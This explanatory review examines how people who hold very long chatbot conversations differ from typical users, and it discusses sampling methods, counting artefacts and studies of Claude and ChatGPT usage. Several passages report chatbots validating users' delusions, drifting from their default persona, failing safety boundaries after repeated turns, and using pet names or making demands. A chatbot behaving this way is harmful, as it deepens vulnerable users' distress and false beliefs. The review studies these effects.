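# How people who hold very long chatbot conversations differ from typical users

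## What counts as a very long conversation, and why its users may differ

In most conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, someone asks a question, reads the reply, perhaps asks for a correction, and leaves. A small minority of conversations run to hundreds of messages, and these attract much of the concern about chatbots' effects on people. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes two reported suicide cases in which the users had talked intensively for weeks or months with companion chatbots, which companies build to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

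Suppose a company searches its logs and finds harmful replies more often in long conversations than in short ones. Length might be the cause, because the model's safety behaviour or the person's judgment weakens as the conversation grows. But people who write hundreds of messages chose to do so, and they may have differed from other users before they started. A cap on length would protect everyone if length causes the harm, but if people in distress simply talk longer, it would just move them to a new conversation while they are still in distress.

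### How long is long

A message is one contribution by the user or the chatbot, and a turn is one user message with its reply. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that in ShareChat, a collection of conversations from several services, the median conversation had three turns for each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and one turn for the search service Perplexity. The means were higher, at 7.5 turns for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Gemini, because a few long conversations raise the mean without changing the median.

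How long a conversation must be to count as unusual depends on the service. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a median of three user turns and a 95th percentile of ten in the customer-service traffic it describes, so a twelve-turn chat there is among the longest 5 per cent. Twelve turns would be ordinary for a programmer working through a bug.

Some researchers instead count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that over 90% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public log, are under 1,000 tokens. But in ThoughtTrace's own data, a chatbot reply was typically about 561 tokens and a user's prompt 13. Two turns can therefore exceed 1,000 tokens, so a high token count may reflect the length of the chatbot's replies more than the user's persistence.

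A very long conversation is a single thread far beyond the usual length. Researchers have no agreed cut-off, so a finding about such threads is hard to interpret without knowing which cut-off the study used. At the extreme, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months.

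### Threads, hours and months

A second difficulty is that "long use" can mean a long thread, many hours a day, or many months with the same product, and a person can be high on one measure and low on the others. The people Moore and colleagues describe, for example, spread their messages over hundreds of conversations.

Three invented users show how having a long conversation differs from using a chatbot heavily. Ana spends a Sunday repairing a program in one thread of 300 messages, then does not open the chatbot for a month. Ben spends three hours every working day on forty new chats, none longer than four messages. Carla has written to a chatbot for ten minutes each evening for two years, starting a new thread every time. Ana has the longest thread, Ben the most hours and Carla the most months. Ben is a heavy user, meaning someone with a large total of messages or hours, but a search for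 long threads would not find him.

Memory features blur the boundary between threads. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to the forum notice *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025). OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the system picks out details that seem relevant rather than retaining everything. Carla's 700 short chats may therefore work partly like one long one.

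How much this carry-over matters to users is less clear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults chatted with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A randomly chosen part of them used a model with access to their earlier chats. Participants noticed the memory easily. It moved their view of the model about three points from tool towards friend on a 100-point scale, but it did not change their emotional and social health or how likeable they found the model.

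Two measures of AI use gave different results in one experiment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation compared with the one-day break. People who had held their accounts for longer benefited more from the break, but those who had spent more hours a day with AI beforehand did not.

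A study that recorded only daily hours would have missed that pattern. But accumulated use may not explain it, because Zhao and colleagues assigned the break at random but not the age of the account, and early adopters may differ from late ones in other ways. They also admitted only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the comparison of hours excludes the lightest users. They did not examine whether the effect varied with thread length.

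### Four explanations for a link between length and harm

Self-selection is the simplest explanation for why these users may differ. People decide how long to talk, and lonely people have more reason to continue. Long conversations would then contain more distress even if the chatbot's messages harmed no one. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that those who felt less socially connected later increased their social use of chatbots.

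A related problem is confounding, in which a third factor causes both the long use and the bad outcome. A bereavement, for example, can leave someone with empty evenings to spend chatting and also bring on depression. In the logs, months of long chats will come before the depression and so will appear to have caused it.

The rival explanation is that length itself affects the model or the user. To isolate this effect, researchers have to set the length themselves. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) took clinical questions and presented the possible answers to 17 language models over successive turns instead of all at once. This reduced accuracy, and the models' ability to hold back from wrong suggestions, by up to 30% on average. No user chose the number of turns, so self-selection cannot account for the drop.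 However, the change altered how the information arrived as well as how long the conversation ran. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) calls the evidence on length in multi-turn conversations scant. In its own experiment on yes-or-no questions, the effects varied with both the length and the kind of conversation built around the question.

The effects of a conversation's content can easily be mistaken for effects of its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely the internal activity of three open models resembled that of their default helpful persona. Other AI models played the user, in conversations of up to 15 turns. Over the same number of turns, the models stayed close to the default when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted how close the next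 reply would be to the default far better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. Length may still have an indirect effect, since what people are willing to write depends on what came earlier in the conversation.

*ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long coding sessions across 23 models. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because *ContextEcho* scored the models' answers rather than measuring their internal activity, and followed some sessions for up to 1,500 steps. Both results make it doubtful that chatbots in general go wrong after a particular number of turns.

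The evidence on users mostly concerns weeks of contact, not the length of a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Their ratings rose by about two points a week on a 100-point scale, whichever version of the model they used. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A comparison group had only one chat, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one chat or a month of them, so the rise is consistent with an effect of repeated use but does not prove it. By contrast, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises an older experiment by Croes and Antheunis (2021), in which people had seven five-minute chats over three weeks and became less attracted to the chatbot.

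Self-selection and an effect of length can also reinforce each other if distress prolongs a conversation that then deepens the distress. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this loop and takes its name from a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce one delusion. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, the user grows more certain, and the next message gives the chatbot more to agree with. In the paper's simulated conversations, paranoia passed in both directions. The simulations show that such a loop is possible, but not how often it occurs in people. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the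 user.

The evidence for a loop in a broader population is partial. Folk and Dunn found that a rise in social chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, after four months according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. But they measured isolation with a single question. Chatbot use predicted no significant decline on their broader and more stable measure of social connection, and they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

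Cause and effect are also hard to separate within a single conversation. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who wanted a long conversation may have been more likely to start a romance. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, name as a central obstacle the difficulty of telling whether a model pushes users towards emotional talk or merely enables what they already wanted.

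### The counting artefact

The last explanation needs no troubled user and no failing model. A longer transcript has more chances to be flagged.

Suppose that an automatic classifier flags 1% of all messages, independently of one another, and that a researcher counts a thread as harmful if it contains at least one flag. A thread of n messages escapes with probability 0.99 to the power n, so the chance of at least one flag is

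1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 10% for 10 messages and about 87% for 200. The long threads look nine times as dangerous, although every message in both groups carried the same risk.

Flags tend to cluster, because one alarming message makes another more likely. At the same overall rate, clustering leaves fewer conversations with any flag, so 87% is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. If the flags are correct, the person in the 200-message conversation received about two harmful messages on average, compared with 0.1 for the person in the short one. Counting flagged conversations is a fair way to measure how many contain harm. To find out whether the model or the user got worse as a conversation went on, researchers have to compare the rates per message early and late. It also matters whether they sample messages or conversations, because a random message is more likely to come from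 a long conversation than a random conversation is to be long.

Phang and colleagues met the artefact in their own work. They ran classifiers for emotional content over ChatGPT conversations and marked a whole conversation if any part of it triggered one. As a check, they rescored each conversation by asking how often a random draw of K messages from it would include a flagged one. With N messages in total and m of them flagged, the score is

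1 − C(N−m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items out of N. If K is 10, a 200-message thread with two flags scores about 0.10 instead of 1, which puts it level with the average ten-message thread in the example above. After this correction the heaviest users in their trial scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern held. Counting had exaggerated the link between heavy use and emotional content without creating it.

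The same arithmetic affects safety tests that report how many turns a model lasts before failing. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng (2026) tested three models in simulated mental-health conversations and found that they crossed a safety boundary after 9.21 turns on average when the pressure followed a fixed course. Cheng interprets this as gradual erosion, but a model with a constant 11% chance of failing at every turn would also last about nine turns on average, without any erosion. It is harder to explain this way why the average fell to 4.64 turns when the simulated user adapted the probing to the model's replies. In that case, the user's behaviour changed how soon the model failed.

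### Who is said to fill the long tail

Discussions of long conversations most often mention lonely people and people emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it, which is different from using it a lot. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used chatbots for company were less lonely than those who did not. Among the companionship users, the more dependent were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often people chatted. The study surveyed people only once, so it cannot show whether loneliness came before or after chatbot use and dependence.

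People in crisis, with suicidal thoughts, mania or a growing delusion, may talk for hours because they cannot sleep or nobody else is awake. Companion role-players keep up a romance or an adventure with a character, and the story has no natural end. Persistent testers continue because they want to see the chatbot fail. They especially complicate counts of harmful replies, because a tester who stops only after getting a harmful reply will produce long conversations that end with one.

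Other people have very long conversations for ordinary reasons. Programmers paste in one error after another, students work through a course, and novelists revise a chapter line by line. A classifier can easily mislabel the novelist as someone in trouble, and Phang and colleagues instructed theirs to ignore the content of any fiction a user wanted help with.

The groups overlap, and people move between them. Someone who uses a chatbot for programming or testing can also be lonely or become attached to it. Mehta and colleagues note that some of the delusional conversations in their logs seemed to begin as role-play or fiction. In the survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Heavy AI users were eleven times as likely as others to have done so. Heavy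 use therefore helps predict emotional use in a population, but emotional use is common and often harmless, and no one can diagnose a person from the length of a conversation alone.

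## What random samples of Claude and ChatGPT conversations show and miss

The companies that run chatbots hold the fullest records of who talks at length. Several studies sample conversations at random from those records. This avoids one serious bias, because a conversation can be included even if nobody shared it, reported it or took it to court. But very long conversations are rare, so they make up only a small part of a random sample.

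### Emotional conversations on Claude

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published one of the largest such studies, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). It used a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations from the Free and Pro plans, held between 6 and 18 April 2025. An AI classifier picked out affective conversations, in which people turned to Claude for interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. These made up 2.9% of all the conversations, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

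Some of the researchers' choices lowered these figures. They first removed conversations meant to create content, including stories and fictional dialogues, and kept role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. This excludes a novelist who spends 300 messages on a chapter. Claude also probably has few companion role-players, because Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic role-play and bans sexually explicit content. Anthropic warns that the results may be very different on platforms built for companionship.

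The classifier also adds some uncertainty. Anthropic reports in the study's *Appendix* (2025) that human raters and Claude agreed on the type of conversation in 84.3% of cases, using 100 conversations that users had agreed to share. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary conversations, about a third of the 2.9% would be false alarms, because the category is so rare.

The study was designed to describe typical use. Anthropic states that it did not examine extreme usage patterns or the reinforcement of delusions, and that it did no user-level analysis. The study does not determine how "power users", who have longer and deeper conversations, turn to Claude for emotional support. The low percentages are good evidence of what most Claude conversations are for, but they don't show how many people are intensely attached to it.

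The researchers looked briefly at Claude threads with at least 50 user messages. People used them to work through psychological trauma and conflicts at work, discuss whether AI is conscious, and collaborate on creative projects. In longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had come for something else. The researchers don't report how many of these threads there were or how common each topic was, so we can't tell whether trauma comes up more often in long threads than in short ones.

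Anthropic also compared the tone of each user's first three messages with that of the last three, leaving out role-play and conversations with fewer than six user messages. Tone typically became slightly more positive. The appendix shows that the changes form a single hump near zero, so there was no large group whose tone got much worse. But the average could easily hide a small group, because if one conversation in 1,000 fell by a full point on the scale of −1 to +1, the average would move by only 0.001. The comparison also uses only six user messages per conversation, even when there are 250.

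### Why 1.15 conversations per user reveals so little

The affective conversations in the sample did not come mostly from a few people who use Claude constantly. According to the appendix, the sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user on average in every affective category.

Suppose 1,000 users supplied 1,150 conversations. Even if ten users supplied all the repeats, those ten would account for 160 conversations, or 14% of the total, and the other 990 would supply one each. So heavy users did not determine the results, at least by number of conversations.

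The 1.15 figure can't describe heavy users, though, because a random sample includes only a fraction of each person's conversations. Suppose Anthropic had sampled one in every 100 conversations, and every affective user had held 20 affective conversations in those 13 days. Each user would have an 18% chance of appearing in the sample, and those who did would average 1.10 sampled conversations. A population made up entirely of frequent users could therefore produce a figure below 1.15.

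The figure also doesn't account for conversation length. Ana, the programmer with a single thread of 300 messages, could appear in the sample only once, just like someone who asked one question. Anthropic cautions that the result doesn't rule out the existence of power users.

### One message from each ChatGPT conversation

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message at random from each. AI classifiers sorted the messages by topic, and no researcher read any of them. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%.

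These shares are far lower than some popular accounts suggest. A 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. As Chatterji and colleagues point out, that ranking came from Reddit and Quora posts and online articles, which are probably unrepresentative of everyday use.

But the categories leave out some of what a companion user writes. The classifier's instructions put a request for an AI girlfriend under role-play, but put "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" under greetings and chitchat, which neither the 1.9% nor the 0.4% includes. Someone who has talked to the same character for months may send many messages that count as chitchat.

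The classifier also used at most the ten preceding messages as context when sorting a message. If a user set up a romance 200 messages earlier, those ten messages might not show it. When the researchers compared the classifier with human raters on 149 messages from a public log, it put fewer of them than the raters did in the broader category of self-expression, which includes personal reflection, role-play and chitchat. The true shares may therefore be somewhat higher.

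The exclusions matter more for the question of who talks at length. Chatterji and colleagues left out:

- users who gave their age as under 18
- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
- users who were not logged in
- conversations that users had deleted
- accounts that were banned or deactivated

They also covered only consumer plans, not business or education ones. Most of these exclusions protect privacy, and they may barely change the share of people asking for recipes, but they could greatly change estimates of rare or extreme use. Bans remove some persistent testers, people may delete the conversations that embarrass them most, and anyone who closes an account after a bad experience removes their whole history from the sample.

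### Severe cases among 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for people in serious trouble, which neither of the previous two studies did. They used 1,499,397 random Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and wanted to know how often a chatbot might lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. A transcript rarely shows whether this happened, so they mostly rated the potential for it.

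A small model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A more capable model then rated those on scales from "none" to "severe". The researchers also rated conditions that might make a person easier to influence, including vulnerability.

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis or imminent danger. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. In a sample of this size, those rates amount to about 5,000 and 1,140 conversations, enough to examine the rare cases closely. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues treat that as a likely lower bound, because people can be misled without showing it in the chat.

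In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model used in the first step discarded 12% of those that the full ratings marked as moderate or severe on any scale. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, probably including some by persistent testers.

Many of the severe cases were long conversations. The study's summaries describe severely vulnerable users in conversations of 15 to more than 300 exchanges, and users with beliefs about persecution in conversations of about 30 to 50 or more. But the rating scale favours long conversations, so these figures don't by themselves show that severe problems are concentrated in them. The instructions for rating distorted beliefs define severe cases partly by sustained validation, illustrate them with conversations of 40 or 50 messages, and tell the model to judge the cumulative effect. A single extreme reply can also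 qualify as severe, but a conversation of four messages offers fewer chances for one.

An AI model wrote the summaries, and Sharma and colleagues found that they did not always match the transcripts. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that descriptions from its analysis tool sometimes overstate safety problems.

In most of the groups with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users typically sought confirmation, received it and built on it. When people asked the chatbot for moral verdicts, however, the pattern was mostly stable. The growth is consistent with long conversations making distortion worse, but a person who already had a developing delusion could produce a similar transcript.

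The most important limit is that privacy restrictions confined the researchers to single transcripts. One in 300 is therefore a share of conversations, and nobody can convert it into a share of people without knowing how those conversations are distributed among users. Suppose 100 people hold 30 conversations each, and 10 of the 3,000 conversations show severe vulnerability. The share of people affected would be 10% if those conversations came from ten people who each had one terrible night, but 1% if they all came from one person who was in crisis for weeks.

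Reading one transcript at a time also hides problems that build up across many threads, each of which might look unremarkable in isolation.

### What different samples would find in the same population

The results of a random sample depend heavily on the sampling unit, which is whatever the researchers draw at random. Suppose a chatbot hosts 1,000,000 conversations, of which 99% have 10 messages and 1% have 500.

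- Short conversations: 990,000 × 10 = 9.9 million messages
- Long conversations: 10,000 × 500 = 5 million messages

The long conversations are 1% of the total but contain about 34% of the messages (5 / 14.9). The average conversation has 14.9 messages, or about 7.5 turns, which matches the average for ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat. Long conversations are rarer in some other collections. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* gives an average of 3.3 turns and a median of two for WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations.

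Now suppose that 10% of the long conversations involve a crisis and none of the short ones do. That makes 1,000 crisis conversations, or 0.1% of the total. A team that draws 1,000 conversations at random will find one on average. But the chance that it finds none at all is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of teams using this design would find no crises, even though one in ten long conversations contains one. A team would have to sample 100,000 conversations to expect 100 cases.

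Sampling by other units gives very different results. The last row of the table assumes that 100,000 people hold ten conversations each, that nobody has more than one long conversation, and that the researchers can see everything each person wrote.

| 1,000 random draws of | Draws that reach a long conversation | Draws that reach a crisis conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 1 |
| Messages | about 336 | about 34 |
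| Conversations, then one message from each | 10 | 1 |
| People | 100 | 10 |

Sampling individual messages yields only fragments of long conversations, though it seems the best way to reach them. If each person in crisis mentions it in 5 of their 500 messages, only 5,000 of the 14.9 million messages reveal a crisis. A random sample of 1,000 messages would then have only about a 29% chance of including at least one of those 5,000. Sampling hours of use would work much the same way, since long conversations take up more hours.

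The third row matches the design Chatterji and colleagues used. Each conversation contributes one message however long it is, and the weights they describe adjust for total message traffic over time, not for the length of each conversation. In the invented population, one draw in 1,000 would land on a crisis conversation, and one in 100 of those would pick a revealing message. Their 1.1 million draws would therefore produce about 11 revealing messages, plus a few others that the classifier might recognise from the preceding context. The study is thus poorly suited to finding crises in very long threads, though its design is fine for studying how people use ChatGPT in general.

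The share of users affected depends on how many people hold the crisis conversations. Among 100,000 users, 1,000 crisis conversations affect 1% if each involves a different person, but only 0.1% if 100 people hold ten each. For similar reasons, OpenAI's rates of distress per user differ from its rates per message. A team can also seek out difficult conversations, as OpenAI does in some of its safety tests, but that sample can't by itself show how common such conversations are.

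Real collections can be even more lopsided than the invented one. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) includes 47 transcripts that users of the companion app Replika donated to researchers. The transcripts average 564 turns, but the median is 30. A few very long transcripts supply most of the roughly 26,000 turns, so a percentage of turns would mainly describe the few people who wrote them. The researchers therefore based their conversation-level analyses on transcripts rather than turns. This keeps the longest transcripts from dominating, but people still chose which ones to donate.

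A large number of messages can also make a study seem to cover more people than it does. *RealCompanion* (2026) contains 27,218 messages from ten users of a companion app. It may show a great deal about how those ten people talk to a companion, but ten people are far too few to show how common their habits are.

### Counting each person once

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. It then filtered them for unique users, which limited the influence of frequent users and left about 639,000 conversations. In about 6% of these, users asked for personal guidance, meaning advice on what to do in their own lives.

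Counting each person once stops frequent users from dominating the percentages, but it also discards most of the sample's data about them. This filter removed more than a third of the conversations, all from people who appeared in the sample more than once.

The 6% doesn't show that the 2.9% of a year earlier had doubled, because the two studies counted conversations differently. Personal guidance includes questions about money, health and careers that the earlier study would not have counted as affective. The earlier study also did not limit each user to one conversation.

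Newer studies record the length of conversations but still can't track individual users. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), by researchers working with Anthropic, covers 249,834 random Claude conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. It includes the number of turns in each, so researchers can compare long conversations with short ones. It leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where some of the longest ordinary sessions may take place.

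Privacy rules also limit what these studies can show about rare users. Anthropic's tool sorts conversations into groups and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. In the invented population, a sample of this size would contain about 250 crisis conversations. If they were spread over many topics, some of the groups could be too small to appear in the results. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially. Each study also draws its own sample, so researchers can't look up the same person a few months later.

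### When a sample contains no cases

A team that finds no crises in its sample can still estimate how common they might be. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a 5% chance of missing every time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", after zero cases in n draws, one can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

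If a sample of 1,000 conversations contains no crises, the upper limit on the crisis rate is 0.3%. In the invented population, that would allow up to 3,000 crisis conversations, three times the true number.

The upper limit on the crisis rate is much higher for long conversations. A sample of 1,000 contains only about ten of them, and if none of the ten involves a crisis, the 95% upper confidence limit is 26%. The same sample could therefore support the claim that crises are rare among all conversations without ruling out that a quarter of the long ones involve one.

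The rule also assumes that researchers would recognise any case in their sample. If a classifier detects only half of the crises, the upper limit on their rate doubles.

Sharma and colleagues' data show how badly this assumption can fail. In 1.5 million conversations, they detected no one who had adopted a moral judgment at odds with their own values. Applying the rule mechanically would put the rate below about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. They had also found no real examples to test the classifier on.

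Even when the rule's assumptions hold, 3/n is an upper limit, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that researchers should combine a zero result with what they already know. They warn that an upper limit chosen out of caution can backfire when used in a later decision. In the invented population, a company that hired crisis staff based on the 0.3% upper limit would prepare for three times as many crises as occur.

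## ChatGPT's heaviest voice users compared with randomly chosen ones

In late 2024, Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied the heavy users whom random samples mostly miss. They identified the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice feature, linked each person's conversations through an internal account identifier, and compared the group with randomly chosen voice users. OpenAI had never before studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025).

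### How people entered the two groups

The platform study covered Advanced Voice Mode, in which the user speaks and ChatGPT answers aloud in real time. Each day, the researchers ranked people by how many voice messages they had sent. Anyone in the top 1,000 joined the heavy-user group and stayed in it until the study ended, even if they hardly used voice again. The control group was a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users, who may differ from ordinary ChatGPT users.

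People qualified as heavy users if they ranked in the top 1,000 on even one day. Because the top 1,000 changed from day to day, about 6,000 people remained even after the researchers kept only those with more than 80% of their conversations in English. Only about half of the heavy users had at least 14 days of use during the study. Some of the others may have joined too late to reach 14 days, but the group probably includes both people who talked to ChatGPT daily and people who had one or two very intense days.

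The ranking counted messages, not conversation length, so a heavy user may never have had a very long conversation. Speaking also raises the count, because people often type several questions into one message but ask them aloud one at a time.

Phang and colleagues chose to study voice users because they expected live speech to bring out more emotional use than typing. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But when they randomly assigned people to voice or text in a four-week trial, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more of these cues. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

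Newer data show the same pattern. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed the histories of 300 people who had each held at least 100 ChatGPT conversations. Users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of audio turns and 13.7% of other turns. A sample of heavy voice users therefore probably contains more emotional use than a sample of equally heavy text users. In the survey behind *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), only 1% of people who used chatbots at least weekly relied mainly on voice replies, while 86.6% relied mainly on text.

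### How the classifiers marked emotional cues

To keep the conversations private, Phang and colleagues had a language model label the transcripts, and no person read them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each of which consists of a question for the model to answer about a conversation. Five cover broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other twenty look for specific cues:

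- Twelve concern the user's messages, for example whether the user seeks emotional support or prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions.
- Six concern the chatbot's messages, for example whether it uses a pet name such as "honey" or claims to be sentient.
- Two concern an exchange between them, for example whether they adopt a relationship title such as "girlfriend".

The system applied a specific classifier only if a related broad one had returned a yes. This saved a lot of computing, because most conversations had little emotional content, but cues went unrecorded in conversations that the broad classifiers missed. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. For each user, they calculated the share of conversations that contained each cue.

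The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. They treat the results as descriptive statistics about groups of conversations and expect some individual labels to be wrong.

### A small minority within the heavy users

In mid-November 2024, the researchers also offered both groups a short survey. They received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the control group and 1,743 from heavy users. The two groups' answers were broadly similar. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group called it a friend or found it more comfortable than face-to-face conversation. Control users were slightly more positive about casual conversations with ChatGPT.

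The survey could easily have missed the heaviest voice users. It appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices. Someone who only spoke to ChatGPT on a phone would not have seen the survey, and those who saw it could ignore it.

The transcripts showed a larger difference. Heavy users had higher rates than the control group on every classifier, and more than twice the control group's rate on some. Phang and colleagues give ChatGPT's use of pet names, expressions of desire and demands on the user as examples of these large gaps. A user may have invited a pet name by flirting, but the rates alone don't show who started it.

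Longer transcripts may account for part of the gap. The researchers' correction for length requires a label for every message, but in the platform study they labelled each conversation as a whole, so the size of the gap after correction is unknown.

Phang and colleagues ranked the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English by how often each cue appeared in their conversations. For most cues, most of these users showed the cue in almost none of their conversations, often fewer than 1%. The rates rose steeply only in the top tenth, where a few users showed the cue in more than half of their conversations.

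A small minority of people can produce a large difference between groups, as an invented example shows. Suppose each group has 1,000 people with equal numbers of conversations, and a typical person in either group shows a cue in 0.5% of them. But 50 of the heavy users and 20 of the controls show it in 50% of theirs. The cue would then appear in about 3% of the heavy users' conversations and 1.5% of the controls'.

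- Heavy users: (50 × 50% + 950 × 0.5%) / 1,000 ≈ 3.0%
- Controls: (20 × 50% + 980 × 0.5%) / 1,000 ≈ 1.5%

The heavy users' average is twice the control users', although 95% of the heavy users behave exactly like a typical control user. This difference would barely change the survey averages. If the 30 extra people all answered "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", the mean would rise by only 0.12 on the researchers' scale from −2 to +2.

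The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that studies have found a correlation between heavy use and indicators of emotional dependence. That correlation can exist even if most heavy users show few of these indicators.

The size of the minority is less certain than its existence, because the researchers sorted people separately for each cue. The people whose conversations contain the most pet names may not be those who most often seek support. With ten cues, the people in the top tenth for at least one could make up anywhere from 10% of the group, if they were the same people each time, to all of it, if there were no overlap.

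Among the roughly 400 heavy users who answered the survey and spoke mostly English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to it in a larger share of their conversations. This suggests that the classifiers' results partly reflect how people see the chatbot.

The results may not extend to other languages or to teenagers. According to OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* (2025), the research covered only English conversations with participants in the United States and excluded anyone who reported being under 18.

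### Three months of tracking

If heavy use gradually makes people more emotional with a chatbot, the cues should become more common over time. To check, Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users for three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that contained each cue, then fitted a straight line through the daily shares. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a small minority of users showed a rise.

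Most people did not become more emotional as they went on, which seems to favour self-selection. But the tracking started only after someone had already had an extremely heavy day, and the researchers acknowledge that this may bias what they observed. Suppose a man grows attached to ChatGPT over several months of typed chats, takes up voice, and enters the group when he is already calling it his best friend every day. The tracking would show no change, although his behaviour had changed a great deal before it began.

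The lines can also slope downwards because people enter the group on a day of extreme use. Someone might talk to ChatGPT for hours after a break-up, enter the group that night, and go back to asking for recipes over the following weeks. Their share of emotional conversations would fall simply because they entered at an unusual moment.

Chance alone would also produce a few rising lines. If people had one conversation a day for 14 days, each with a constant 10% chance of containing the cue, I calculate that roughly one in six would show a rise of 25 percentage points or more from the first day to the last, and just as many would show a fall of that size. This calculation uses the simplest version of the fitting method, a line through yes-or-no daily values. More days or more conversations would shrink these accidental trends, but some of the people with the steepest rises may not have changed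 at all.

Phang and colleagues draw no causal conclusion. They had no information about events in users' lives, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something outside the conversation was responsible when a user's conversations became more emotional.

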